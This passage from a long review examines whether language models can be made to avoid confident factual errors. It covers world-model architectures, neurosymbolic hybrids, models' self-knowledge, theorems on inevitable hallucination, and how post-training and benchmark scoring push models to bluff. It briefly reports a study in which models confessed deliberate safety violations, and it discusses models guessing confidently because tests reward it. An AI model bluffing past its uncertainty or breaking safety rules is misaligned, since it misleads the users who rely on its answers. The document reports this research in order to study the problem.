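LeCun's alternative starts with the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. A generative model that learns from video tries to predict the next frames in full, including unpredictable details such as the movement of every leaf on a tree. A JEPA converts what it has seen and what comes next into representations, which are shorter lists of numbers, and learns to predict the second representation from the first. These representations can omit the movement of the leaves but keep the position of a car in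 front of the tree. The prediction error serves as the energy, so a plausible continuation has lower energy than an implausible one.

This kind of training can easily fail by leading the network to give everything the same representation. Its predictions are then always perfect, and the energy is low for every continuation, possible or not. LeCun calls this collapse. To prevent it, the training objective also rewards representations that carry a lot of information about the network's inputs.

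A JEPA on its own only predicts. To act, LeCun's proposed system would use it as a world model inside a planning loop:

1. A perception module estimates the current state of the world.
2. An actor module proposes a sequence of actions.
3. The world model predicts the states that would follow.
4. A cost module scores those states by their distance from the goal, and adds penalties for breaking safety rules.
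5. The system adjusts the actions to lower the total cost, and only then carries them out.

LeCun's example is a trip from New York University to Paris. A high-level planner sets the goal of reaching the airport, a lower-level planner works out how to hail a taxi, and so on down to getting out of the office chair. Engineers already control machines in a similar way, called model predictive control. A system that planned this way would have a filter by design, because it would predict how a plan would change the world and discard a bad plan before acting on it. It is less clear how the system would check a statement such as a person's birthday, because a wrong date has no visible consequences for the model to predict.

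Evidence for the approach comes mainly from video and robotics. PPC Land reports that in V-JEPA, a version Meta trained on video, prediction error rises sharply when objects in a clip break the laws of physics. A filter needs this kind of signal, although here it reflects surprising input rather than errors in the model's own output. Balestriero (2026), in *LeWAM*, trained a JEPA together with the component that chooses its actions. This raised success at planning from images, relative to earlier JEPAs, from 28.6% to 89.7% on tasks with a lot of physical contact and from 10.9% to 46.2% on tasks with long sequences of actions. The system still failed more than half of the long tasks, and none of the tests involved factual claims.

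LeCun told Meta in November 2025 that he was leaving, and raised a reported $1 billion for a new company, AMI Labs (Dina, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, 2026). Papers from LeCun's circle in late May supported the JEPA training method but found current models brittle, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026). In September, Michael Rabbat, one of the company's vice-presidents, said it was in a "research and building phase" and declined to discuss products, according to ClawBeat's summary of a TechCrunch report, *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026). The company has therefore not yet publicly tested whether its approach reduces false statements.

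World models also do not have to replace autoregressive models. World Labs' *Atlas* (2026) describes a world model for images, video and 3D scenes that combines an autoregressive transformer with diffusion, a method that builds an output over several rounds.

### Marcus's case for joining networks to symbols

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, criticises the same models but proposes a different remedy. Belle and Marcus (2026), in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, argue that purely neural models have "perhaps fundamentally irreparable" limitations and that developers should combine them with symbolic systems, programs such as calculators and logic solvers that apply explicit rules. One of their reasons is that a network produces probabilities over possible outputs, so it always has some chance of picking one that breaks a rule. Softmax, for instance, gives every token some chance of being drawn.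 A program that enforces the rule can exclude any output that breaks it.

In several of the hybrids that Belle and Marcus describe, the network interprets the question and the symbolic part works out the answer. A language model asked how far Chicago is from Tokyo may generate a wrong number. With a plug-in for Wolfram Alpha, a computational reference service, it can convert the question into a formal query and look up the distance. Logic-LM similarly uses a language model to translate puzzles into logical formulas, which a separate program solves.

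Marcus's best evidence is a robotics experiment from Tufts University. He reports in *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI* that a hybrid with a symbolic planner solved a three-block version of the Tower of Hanoi puzzle 95% of the time, against 34% for the best purely neural model. On a four-block version that was new to the systems, the hybrid succeeded 78% of the time and the neural models never did. Marcus adds that the hybrid was purpose-built for the task and that the approach is "not a panacea". A planner can also apply the puzzle's rules to any number of blocks, but there are no such rules for birthdays, so a symbolic system could help with them only by looking them up.

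Marcus makes the bolder claim that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, is better because it is neurosymbolic, not because of scaling. His evidence in *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM* is leaked source code with a 3,167-line component full of if-then rules. The leak does not establish his claim, because most large programs contain many if-then rules and Marcus does not compare the tool with and without these ones. The rules also surround a language model without changing its design, so even if Marcus is right about their value, they are evidence for changing the system around the model, not the model itself.

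Past results give some reason to doubt this remedy. In an essay described by Scientific American, the computer scientist Richard Sutton argues that systems with a lot of data and computing power have repeatedly beaten systems that rely on human rules, as in chess, though many researchers think he overstates his case. Belle and Marcus themselves say that symbolic components are probably necessary but not sufficient. They also warn that a network's output may violate rules that developers build into its training objective, which is a reason to keep the rules in a separate program.

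### How the prediction has held up

LeCun's 2024 slides list reasoning, planning, mathematics and tool use among what autoregressive models do badly. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used its Claude models to prove the Riemann hypothesis, then the most famous open problem in mathematics. Aaronson notes in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the proof has 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Williams reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) that independent mathematicians confirmed the proof with several proof checkers.

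Even if each line were a single token, LeCun's formula would give a proof of that length a 50% chance of being flawless only if e were below one in 25 million. It is much more likely that Claude made many errors, which Lean's checks helped Alpöge and Claude find and replace. The formula does not describe that process. But the checks came from outside the network, which fits the view that the network cannot provide them itself. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, stresses that the proof also depended on months of guidance from Alpöge and on a library of over two million lines of formal mathematics, and that fields such as medicine have nothing comparable.

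Formal checking cannot account for all the recent mathematics, though. Xena's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) reports that OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026 and that about 45% came with Lean code. Three of the roughly 400 others had been retracted by 12 November, all because of a sign error. More errors may be found, and Marcus's *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop* (2026) points out that OpenAI disclosed neither its procedure nor how often the model failed. But if e were 0.1% and the model never recovered from an error, a 10,000-token paper would be correct about once in 22,000 attempts. OpenAI's models must have a much lower error rate, correct many of their errors or discard a great many failed drafts.

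LeCun remains unconvinced by the Riemann proof. Imperatrice (2026), in *« La superintelligence est en train d'arriver »*, reports his reply that an AI that still cannot drive is a funny kind of superintelligence. Dina reports that in July he granted that language models are useful and handle sequences of symbols well, but maintained that they will not lead to real intelligence. That may be true, but it is a different claim from saying nobody can make them factual.

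The claim about facts has held up better than the one about mathematics. Claude Fable 5.2, the leading model on the AA-Omniscience board, still answers about 12% of the questions wrong. But length is a poor explanation for these errors. Factual questions usually need only short answers, where compounding errors should do the least harm, and models from the same company helped produce a correct proof of 17.4 million lines. The model more likely lacks the fact and has nothing to check its answer against. A new architecture would have the same problem unless it had another source of information.

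## The view that models already know and training hides it

LeCun blames confident errors on a design with no step for judging an answer. The opposing view is that today's networks can already judge their answers fairly well, and that training gives this judgement too little influence over what they write. In an experiment that provided the early evidence for this view, researchers asked models whether their own answers were true.

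### Asking a model about its own answers

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tested language models built at Anthropic, the largest with 52 billion weights. Most of the tests used models that had only been pretrained. The researchers had a model answer a question, then put both into a new prompt that asked whether the answer was (A) true or (B) false. P(True) is their name for the probability the model assigned to "(A)" as the next token. It comes from the same softmax that produces ordinary text, so it requires no new component.

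Without well-chosen prompts, P(True) stayed close to 50% and was a poor signal. It improved when the prompt included 20 solved examples, and on short questions it improved further when the prompt also showed several of the model's answers to the same question. Answers with a P(True) above 50% were then much more likely to be right than the model's answers overall, and this advantage grew with model size.

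A second measure, P(IK) (for "I know"), is the model's estimate, before it proposes any answer, of the probability that it can answer a question. To train it, the researchers sampled 30 answers to each of many trivia questions. If 20 were right, they put the question into the training data 20 times with the label "know" and 10 times with "don't know". They added a small output that reads the hidden state at the end of the question, and trained the whole network to predict the labels. The table shows how well P(IK) separated questions the largest model could usually answer from the rest.

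| Test questions | AUROC after training on trivia only | AUROC after training on the first four kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Arithmetic | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Completing a passage | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| Writing Python functions | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| Maths word problems | 0.62 | 0.75 |

The signal was strong on familiar kinds of question and transferred unevenly to new ones. It also changed with the information in the prompt. For a question asking which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, the model's P(IK) rose from 18% to 78% when the prompt included a Wikipedia article with the answer.

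P(IK) might measure how hard a question is for any model, rather than what this model knows. Kadavath and colleagues tested this by training two models of the same design on different text. Each model's P(IK) averaged about 47% on questions that only it got right, and 41% on questions that only the other got right. P(IK) therefore seems to reflect mostly general difficulty, and only slightly what the particular model knows. A filter could still use P(IK), but it would tend to block obscure facts that the model happens to know.

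P(True) is better evidence than P(IK) that models already know when they are wrong, because it involved no extra training. P(IK) shows only that a standard network can learn to predict its own success.

### Why pretraining produces guesses anyway

Kalai and colleagues (2025) explain why a pretrained model would still make up birthdays. They use a reduction to prove that generating valid statements is at least as hard as recognising them.

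The recognition test, called Is-It-Valid, consists half of valid statements and half of randomly chosen errors. Any language model can serve as a classifier for this test. It counts a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of possible errors. With V as the number of valid statements, the proof shows that

generation error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − V/E − δ

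The last term, δ, is the difference between the total probability that the model assigns to statements above the cutoff and their total probability in its training text. Pretraining tends to make δ small, because a model with a large δ could fit the text better just by scaling those probabilities up or down.

Suppose a model can make only 365 statements, one for each possible date of a person's birthday, and has no information about which is right. One statement is valid and 364 are errors. The model gives each a probability of 1/365, which is below the cutoff of 1/364, so the classifier rejects them all. Its only mistake is rejecting the valid statement, but that statement makes up half the test, so its misclassification rate is one half. No statement is above the cutoff, so δ is zero. The bound is then 1 − 1/364, or 99.725%, and the model's actual error rate is 364/365, or 99.726%.

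A model that always writes "I don't know" makes no errors. This is consistent with the theorem because such a model has a large δ. Its output no longer matches its training text, which usually gives a date. Post-training can move a model away from that text, so Kalai and colleagues regard hallucinations as inevitable only for base models, which have only been pretrained. They added in 2026 that a model that does not hallucinate should be poorly calibrated, but by this they mean that its δ should be large. A model can stop imitating its training text and still state confidence that matches its accuracy.

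The bound holds for any architecture, though a bad design can add more errors. Kalai and colleagues give the example of the trigram models of the 1980s, which predicted each word from the previous two. When such a model completes "was completely out of", its prediction is the same whether the sentence began with "She lost it" or "He lost it". If both openings are equally common, it gets "her mind" or "his mind" wrong at least half the time. A design that uses the whole sentence removes that error but not the error about the birthday.

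### What the tests reward

Post-training could teach models to say "I don't know", but the usual tests discourage it. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, uses language models to grade replies out of 10. Under its instructions, a reply that does not help the user gets 3 or 4, and a fair reply that may contain hallucinations gets 5 or 6, so a bluff can still score higher than "I don't know".

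Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold t in each question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. This gives the same incentives as the version described earlier, in which abstaining earns t points. For t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points, though the 2025 paper misprints it as 2. A model that is 60% sure has an expected score of 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 if it answers, so abstaining is better.

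| Threshold t | Penalty | Expected score at 60% confidence | Expected score at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.60 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.00 | 0.50 |

A model can adjust to a scoring rule if the prompt states it. In the 2026 study, Kalai and colleagues scored four leading models with a penalty of 1, first without the rule in the prompt and then with it. Stating the rule raised GPT-5's average score from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22, with smaller gains for Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. The weights were the same in both runs, so the models must already have had some information about which answers were doubtful. That information was not enough at the higher penalties mentioned earlier, where always abstaining scored better.

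These results don't show that benchmark scoring caused the overconfidence. Nobody in the study trained a model under the new rule, and post-training could make models overconfident in other ways.

### What post-training does to confidence

If training hides uncertainty, base models should be better calibrated than the assistants made from them. OpenAI saw this in GPT-4, which was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and much less so afterwards. *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared five base models with their post-trained versions on about 22,000 factual questions. It measured confidence by the average probability of the tokens in an answer, and counted wrong answers with at least 95% confidence.

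The table's last column gives the expected calibration error. To compute it, researchers sort answers into bands by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each band, and average the gaps, giving more weight to bands with more answers. The third column is calculated from the paper's counts.

| Model (base → post-trained) | Wrong answers at 95%+ confidence | Share of all 95%+ answers that were wrong | Calibration error |
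|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 97 → 1,366 | 4% → 25% | 0.10 → 0.38 |
| Qwen3-8B | 50 → 1,768 | 3% → 26% | 0.04 → 0.40 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 38 → 596 | 3% → 11% | 0.02 → 0.26 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 56 → 560 | 3% → 11% | 0.02 → 0.26 |
| Qwen3-14B | 104 → 2,061 | 4% → 23% | 0.07 → 0.37 |

The two versions of each model have the same architecture, so architecture cannot explain the increase. This is probably the best evidence for the training view, though all five models are small by current standards.

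Huang and colleagues attribute most of the increase to the changed weights rather than the chat format, but their control experiment suggests a more even split. When they gave post-trained models the plain prompts used for the base models, confident errors were still 4 to 14 times as common as in the base models. But that was only about half of the full increase for Mistral-7B, a third for Qwen3-8B and a seventh for LLaMA-3-8B. The rest appeared only in the chat format. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that post-trained models are more confident in an answer when the prompt presents it as their own than when it comes from the user, which may be one reason the chat format adds confident errors.

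The kind of post-training also seems to matter. Pretraining rewards a model for matching the probabilities in its text, whereas reinforcement learning rewards the responses that score best, which pushes probability towards a single answer. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) cites evidence that reward models, which often do this scoring, tend to score confident responses higher whether or not the responses are right.

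*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) compared training methods by applying each to Qwen3-4B-Instruct on the same tasks. The model started with a calibration error of 0.163. Supervised fine-tuning, which has a model imitate example answers, reduced this to 0.034, with an AUROC of 0.879. Reinforcement learning reduced it only to 0.135, and the paper attributes this reduction to higher accuracy, which narrowed the gap between accuracy and confidence.

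But imitation does not always help. *BaseCal* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that every stage of post-training worsened the calibration of the open model Olmo2. The training examples may explain the difference. For its trivia and maths questions, *Know When You're Wrong* used correct answers that the model itself had generated, and its training data included practice at self-evaluation.

Base models have their own problem with long passages, so returning to them would not be ideal either. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, studied passages of up to 1,024 tokens instead of short answers. They measured entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens. Human text stays about equally unpredictable throughout, but in text by base models the entropy kept rising as errors accumulated. This supports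 LeCun's worry about drift better than his formula does. Larger models did little better on ordinary prose, where the researchers estimate that cutting the problem tenfold would take about ten billion times as much data. Post-training lowered the entropy, but left the largest models with too little. Some of the overconfidence may therefore be a side effect of making models coherent over long passages.

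### Hidden or damaged?

An overconfident model may still have the original signal. If post-training only raises the confidence figures, it should be possible to lower them again. Kadavath and colleagues did this for an early assistant by raising the softmax temperature to 2.5, which spreads probability more evenly. The same setting largely corrected calibration on three different tests.

Tan and colleagues got a similar result with newer models. They trained a linear map to convert a post-trained model's final hidden states into those of its base model, then used the base model's output layer to compute a new confidence for each answer. On trivia questions, this cut the calibration error from 0.17 to 0.04 for Llama 3.1, from 0.34 to 0.14 for Qwen2.5 and from 0.21 to 0.03 for Olmo2. The method used no labels showing which answers were right, so the information about correctness must largely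 have survived in the hidden states. On a harder set of questions, Llama's error fell only from 0.45 to 0.25.

Other evidence suggests that post-training damages a model's ability to detect its errors rather than just hiding it. One way to detect errors is semantic entropy, which measures how much a model's repeated answers differ in meaning. Huang and colleagues report that its AUROC was 0.78 for base models but 0.51 for post-trained ones, where 0.5 is chance. They describe this alongside an experiment that resampled only confident errors. Repeated answers are most likely to agree in those cases, so the 0.51 may understate how well the method works on questions in general.

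The researchers also converted the hidden state at each layer of Mistral-7B into token scores. When the model was confidently wrong, the wrong token's lead stayed near zero through most of the network, then grew to more than 4 points in roughly the last 15% of layers. Under softmax, a 4-point lead makes a token about 55 times as likely as its rival. This fits the idea that post-training adds confidence in the late layers. But confident right answers developed in much the same way, so this method did not reveal errors early, though trained probes might.

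### If the signal is weak

A filter depends on discrimination, the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, so repairing a model's calibration would not be enough. Yona and colleagues reviewed published results on factual questions and found that AUROC, a measure of discrimination, usually falls between 0.70 and 0.85. In their simulation of a well-calibrated model with an AUROC of 0.71, cutting the error rate from 25% to 5% meant discarding 52% of the right answers.

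A scoring rule cannot create an internal signal of which answers are wrong. Suppose a model is right on 40% of questions but cannot tell which ones. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 3 and abstaining scores 0, answering everything has an expected score of 0.4 − 0.6 × 3 = −1.4 per question. The model's best policy is then to abstain every time, so the rule would only replace constant guessing with constant abstention. Yona and colleagues think a similar problem limits real training. They cite a 2025 study by Joglekar and co-authors in which models learned to confess deliberate safety violations but not hallucinations, possibly because nothing inside the models marked the hallucinations as errors.

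Results for GPT-5-mini suggest that its signal is far from absent. Kalai and colleagues gave it the factual questions of SimpleQA twice, once with no scoring rule and once with an instruction to make its best guess:

| GPT-5-mini | No rule stated | Told to guess |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 16.0% | 21.8% |
| Wrong | 20.8% | 76.7% |
| Abstained | 63.2% | 1.5% |

Without the instruction, the model was right on 43% of the questions it attempted. If those answers stayed the same in the second run, it was right on only about 9% of the questions it had previously declined. Its abstentions removed 73% of the errors but also 27% of the right answers. Treated as a confidence signal with two levels, the decision to answer has an AUROC of about 0.73, near the bottom of the range that Yona and colleagues found. A standard architecture can therefore support a useful filter, but this filter still let through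 more wrong answers than right ones.

Incentives could also affect whether anyone improves the signal, because accuracy scoring rewards a model for better telling its right answers from its wrong ones only if that produces more right answers. The answer-twice check that Kalai and colleagues tested lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 49% to 42%, so a developer judged on accuracy would reject it. With a stated penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, the same check raised GPT-5's score from 0.18 to 0.30.

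Yona and colleagues propose a less demanding goal than separating truth from error. A model could say "I am uncertain" whenever it would likely give a conflicting answer if asked again. This requires the model to report only its own state, and the approach would have worked for the three birthdays DeepSeek-V3 gave. But when Huang and colleagues resampled their post-trained models' confident errors ten times each, the models kept giving the same false answer in 68% of cases, and this hedge would miss those errors.

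## The view that no internal filter can be good enough

Some false answers come back every time a user repeats the question, so neither resampling nor hedging based on resampling would catch them. On the third view, errors like these limit every internal filter, whatever the architecture and training. The evidence for this view includes several papers that prove, under certain conditions, either that a language model must make errors or that no detector can reliably find them. It also includes measurements of how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

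### A truth built to contradict every model

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, prove the broadest of these theorems. They treat a language model as a computable function, a program that turns any prompt into an output and always finishes. They represent the truth as a second computable function, which assigns exactly one correct output to every prompt. Developers may train the model on as many correct examples as they like. The model hallucinates if, at every stage of training, it answers at least one prompt incorrectly.

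The proof constructs a truth that no model on a list can match. Number all the models, counting each stage of training as a separate model, and number all possible prompts. Then let the correct answer to prompt 0 be something other than model 0's output, the correct answer to prompt 1 something other than model 1's output, and so on. With yes-or-no answers, the construction might begin like this:

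| | Prompt 0 | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 0 | **yes** | no | no |
| Model 1 | no | **no** | yes |
| Model 2 | yes | yes | **yes** |
| Truth | no | yes | no |

Every model is wrong about the prompt with the same number as the model. In a stronger version of the argument, the correct answer to each prompt differs from the output of every model with that number or a lower one, so every model is wrong about infinitely many prompts. The list can include every existing language model, and the argument doesn't depend on their architecture or training. Xu and colleagues conclude that no model can keep itself from hallucinating.

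The proof defines the correct answers in terms of the models' own outputs, though, and nothing suggests that real facts, such as people's birthdays, follow such a pattern. The theorem also covers any brain that a computer could simulate, so it gives no reason to expect less of a machine's filter than of a person's. Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, add that the definition of hallucination makes the result much easier to prove. Their example is a model that has to predict the next digit in a sequence of 0s and 1s. If either digit could come next, the model has no way to determine which one will.

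A model can also fail on infinitely many prompts but do so very rarely. Suppose users send one prompt half the time, a second a quarter of the time, a third an eighth of the time, and so on. A model that fails on all but the 20 most common prompts would fail about once in a million uses. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) make a similar reply in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, and argue that "innate" inevitability cannot explain the practical problems of language models.

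Xu and colleagues describe two exceptions to their theorem. The first is a model that always abstains, but once a model answers a question from outside its training data, they can define the correct answers so that its answer is wrong. The second is a model that consults a database or search engine, because the proof assumes that training examples are the model's only source of information about the truth.

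### Facts that appear only once

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* goes further than Xu and colleagues by giving a minimum error rate. It deals with arbitrary facts, which no rule could predict, such as what a particular person had for lunch last Tuesday. The proof makes several simplifying assumptions:

- The training text contains no errors, and each document states at most one such fact.
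- False statements of this kind far outnumber true ones.
- The training text gives no reason to think that one unseen statement is likelier to be true than another.
- The model writes without a prompt.

The argument relies on an estimate that I. J. Good published in 1953. The chance that the next item in a sample will be new is roughly the share of items that have appeared exactly once so far. If half the lunch reports in the training text describe a lunch that no other document mentions, about half of future lunch reports will describe lunches missing from that text. A model that reproduces the statistics of the text must therefore describe an unseen lunch about half the time. It cannot tell which unseen lunches really happened, and almost all the possible ones did not, so nearly all of these reports will be false.

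For at least 99% of possible training sets, the result is

hallucination rate ≥ M − C − 300 × F/H − 7/√n

Here n is the number of documents and M is the number of facts that appear exactly once, divided by n. C measures miscalibration, and F/H is the number of true statements divided by the number of false ones. If the model is perfectly calibrated, half of a million documents contain a fact found nowhere else, and there are a million false statements for each true one, the minimum is 0.5 − 0 − 0.0003 − 0.007, or about 49%.

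This version of the bound is almost useless for birthdays. Each person has one correct birthday and only 364 wrong ones, so the third term alone subtracts 300/364, or about 82 percentage points. The later proof by Kalai and colleagues extends the result to questions and to models that can say "I don't know". If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, they expect a base model to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthdays.

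Calibration here, as in the later proof, means matching the statistics of real text, not stating accurate confidence. A model that stops imitating its training text can therefore avoid hallucinating. Despite its title, the paper cautions against concluding that hallucination is inevitable.

The theorem also gives no reason to expect errors about facts that many documents repeat, such as book titles, or facts that follow rules, such as sums. Kalai and Vempala suggest that different architectures and learning algorithms might reduce those errors, so the architectural view could still be partly right.

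More importantly, the theorem limits what a model generates but doesn't limit what it can detect. A model that could identify all its own inventions would still have to produce them if it only imitated its training text, but a filter could then remove them.

### Accuracy against coverage

A model can avoid errors by repeating a few safe statements. Kalavasis and colleagues investigate whether it can avoid them while still being able to produce every true statement. In their setting, the set of true statements is unknown but belongs to a known list of possible sets. The model learns from random true statements. It is consistent if, given enough of them, it generates only true statements it has not seen. It has breadth if it can generate all of those unseen true statements.

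A small example, adapted from E. Mark Gold's 1967 work on language learning, shows why the two can conflict. Suppose the statements are whole numbers. Every even number is true, and odd numbers are true up to an unknown limit, or possibly without limit.

Suppose the largest odd number in the training data so far is 99. If the model generates 101, it may be hallucinating, because the limit may be 99. If there is no limit, a model that never goes beyond the odd numbers it has seen will always miss infinitely many true ones. More data does not resolve this, because the same choice arises at the next odd number. The model could safely generate only even numbers, but then it would lack breadth.

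The theorem generalises this example. If true statements alone cannot eventually identify which set on a list of possible sets is the true one, no model that writes token by token can achieve both consistency and breadth. This condition holds for most interesting lists. The theorem applies even if the model does a lot of computation for each token or calls other systems, such as a code interpreter or a diffusion model. Later work found lists for which no generator of any kind can achieve both, so a new architecture would not remove the conflict for those lists.

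But the theorem concerns complete coverage with unlimited data and gives no error rate for a real model. Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan had already proved that, in this setting, an algorithm can always learn to avoid errors if it doesn't have to cover every true statement. In 2025, Kleinberg and Fan Wei designed an algorithm that eventually makes no errors and still covers a meaningful fraction of the true statements.

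Yona and colleagues describe the theorem as proving that output diversity must fall drastically once hallucinations drop below a critical rate. This overstates the result, because Kalavasis and colleagues leave open how much coverage a model must give up at a given error rate. They also stress that a model can achieve both consistency and breadth if it learns from false statements as well as true ones.

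### What a detector can learn from true statements

The difference between true and false examples also matters for detectors. In *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) study a detector that receives true statements one at a time and can check whether a model can generate any given statement. After seeing enough true statements, the detector must correctly decide whether the model can generate any false ones. They prove that such a detector exists only if the full set of true statements can be identified from true examples alone.

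In the number example, suppose the model can generate every odd number, and the detector has been given the odd numbers up to 99 as true examples. The model hallucinates if the true set ends at 99, but not if the set includes every odd number. More true examples can't show which is the case, because after each one the set could still end there or continue without limit.

Labelled errors make detection possible. Suppose the detector works through a list that eventually includes every statement, each labelled true or false, and raises an alarm if the model can generate a statement labelled false. In the number example, the label "101: false" is enough. The detector will eventually reach a falsehood if the model can generate any, and will never raise an alarm if it can't. This works for every list of possible sets that the theory covers.

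Karbasi and colleagues regard this as theoretical support for human feedback in post-training. The support seems limited, because this detector learns nothing general from its labels. It only checks labelled falsehoods until it finds one that the model can generate. For birthdays, that would mean labelling wrong dates person by person. Karbasi and colleagues leave open how many labels a reliable detector needs and whether it would still work if some labels were wrong.

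Their detector also evaluates the model as a whole, whereas a filter has to evaluate individual answers. Gold proved that a learner given statements labelled true or false eventually identifies the true set, after which it could check any individual answer. But this may take an impractical number of examples.

A practical filter has an easier task in some ways than the detector in the theorem. It can use the model's hidden states, which that detector is not given, and it can be useful without being perfect.

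### The discrimination gap

None of these theorems depends on the transformer, so they don't favour a new architecture over better training. They rule out a perfect filter under strict conditions, but people don't have one either. A filter's practical value depends on how many right answers it must withhold to block most of the wrong ones.

Yona and colleagues conjecture that this loss is unavoidably large. They think language models have become more accurate mainly by storing more facts, not by getting better at separating what they know from what they don't. The published AUROCs they cite include an average of 0.79 across 30 combinations of model and task, a best value of 0.79 for GPT-4 on medical questions, and 0.68 to 0.72 for GPT-4o-mini on biographies. Those two models are now old, and the values also depend on how researchers extract the confidence signal.

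To show what such values mean in practice, Yona and colleagues ran a simulation:

1. They created 25,000 answers, of which 75% were right and 25% wrong.
2. They gave every answer a random confidence score. Right answers tended to score high and wrong ones low, but the two groups overlapped heavily, as in published data.
3. They adjusted the scores until calibration was almost perfect, so that miscalibration could not explain the outcome.
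4. They raised a cutoff from 0 to 1, withheld every answer below it, and counted the right and wrong answers that remained.

With these scores, which had an AUROC of 0.71, the 52% loss of right answers described earlier works out like this for every 100 questions:

| | Without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 75 | 36 |
| Wrong answers | 25 | 5 |
| Withheld | 0 | 59 |

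Even then, 5 of the 41 remaining answers, or 12%, are wrong. Under the simulation's score distributions, reducing that share to 5% would mean discarding about 97% of the right answers.

A filter that better separates right answers from wrong ones discards considerably fewer right answers. At an AUROC of 0.85, the top of the usual range, cutting errors from 25% to 5% of all questions still discards about 28% of the right answers. That share falls below 5% only at an AUROC of 0.95 or more. Yona and colleagues know of no method that reaches this level on questions that depend heavily on stored knowledge.

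The simulation illustrates the loss of right answers but does not measure it for a real model, because filters with the same AUROC can discard different shares of right answers. GPT-5-mini's abstentions on SimpleQA removed 73% of its errors and 27% of its right answers. A filter with the simulation's scores would have to discard about 44% of the right answers to remove the same share of errors, although the two AUROC values are almost equal. Yona and colleagues recommend that researchers publish the whole trade-off curve instead of one number.

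They also plot leading models' results on SimpleQA Verified, a revised version of SimpleQA. Most of the models answer nearly everything and make many errors. The ones that make fewer errors abstain more and give fewer right answers. No model combines high accuracy with few errors.

This pattern fits both the conjecture and the training view. If the usual tests reward guessing, developers have little reason to build a model that abstains selectively, even if they could. The plot shows the balance developers have chosen between answers and errors, and the models' internal signals might allow a better one. Newer frontier models provide a better test.

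### Reporting uncertainty instead of abstaining

Yona and colleagues propose avoiding this loss by having the model answer and say how sure it is. Suppose a model is 60% confident in each of 100 answers and 60 of them are right. If it abstains on them all, it withholds 60 right answers. If it states them all as facts, it makes 40 confident errors. If it presents them as uncertain, the user gets the 60 right answers with a warning.

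The warning has to reflect the model's own state in each case, which Yona and colleagues call faithful uncertainty. They measure it by comparing two numbers. Intrinsic confidence is the share of repeated answers that do not contradict the original one. Decisiveness is the probability that a reader would give the claim based only on its wording, and in practice another language model estimates it. For a response that makes a single claim,

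faithfulness = 1 − |decisiveness − intrinsic confidence|

Suppose a model gives Kalai's birthday as 15 June, and nine of ten further attempts produce other dates. Its intrinsic confidence is 0.1. If it states the date as a plain fact and the wording suggests a 95% chance of being right, its faithfulness is 1 − (0.95 − 0.1), or 0.15. If it writes "possibly 15 June, but I am not sure" and the wording suggests a 30% chance, its faithfulness is 1 − (0.3 − 0.1), or 0.8.

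A model that is confident about most questions could get a high average faithfulness score by always sounding sure. The researchers therefore average faithfulness separately at each level of confidence and weight the levels equally. On this measure, a model whose wording is unrelated to its confidence scores 0.5. Leading models typically score between 0.5 and 0.7, so their hedges carry little information.

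Yona and colleagues think models can do much better, because whether a model would change its answer depends on its weights and the prompt, not on Kalai's real birthday. The limits on learning facts about the world therefore do not apply. They expect progress from "architectural improvements, data modifications and better training recipes". They cite early successes with prompting, fine-tuning and changes to hidden states. They also cite evidence that reasoning models express their confidence better even when they hallucinate more.

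They don't specify what the architectural improvements would be. A model's weights determine its confidence, but the network may not be able to use this information while it writes. A program around the model can measure intrinsic confidence by sampling ten answers and comparing them, but a model writing a single answer has to predict that variation from its hidden states. A design that compared several drafts before answering would have more direct evidence, but it would need more computation. A new architecture might therefore help, but the argument doesn't show that one is necessary.

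Training a model to hedge faithfully is also difficult, because the right hedge depends on what information the model has at that moment. A fixed set of examples may train it to answer "I don't know" when it has the relevant fact, or to sound sure when it doesn't. It might also learn a shortcut, such as hedging whenever a question mentions an obscure person, instead of using its internal confidence.

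Even a perfectly faithful model would make what Yona and colleagues call "honest mistakes", where the model is consistently confident and wrong. A model that gave 15 June in all ten attempts would be faithful if it stated the date as a fact. Yona and colleagues think only more knowledge can fix such errors. Hedging lowers the hallucination rate only as Yona and colleagues define it, and does not correct the errors it marks, so someone who needs a reliable date still has to look it up. But the user, or a program with access to a search engine, can use the hedge to decide when to check.

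### Whether better probes would close the gap

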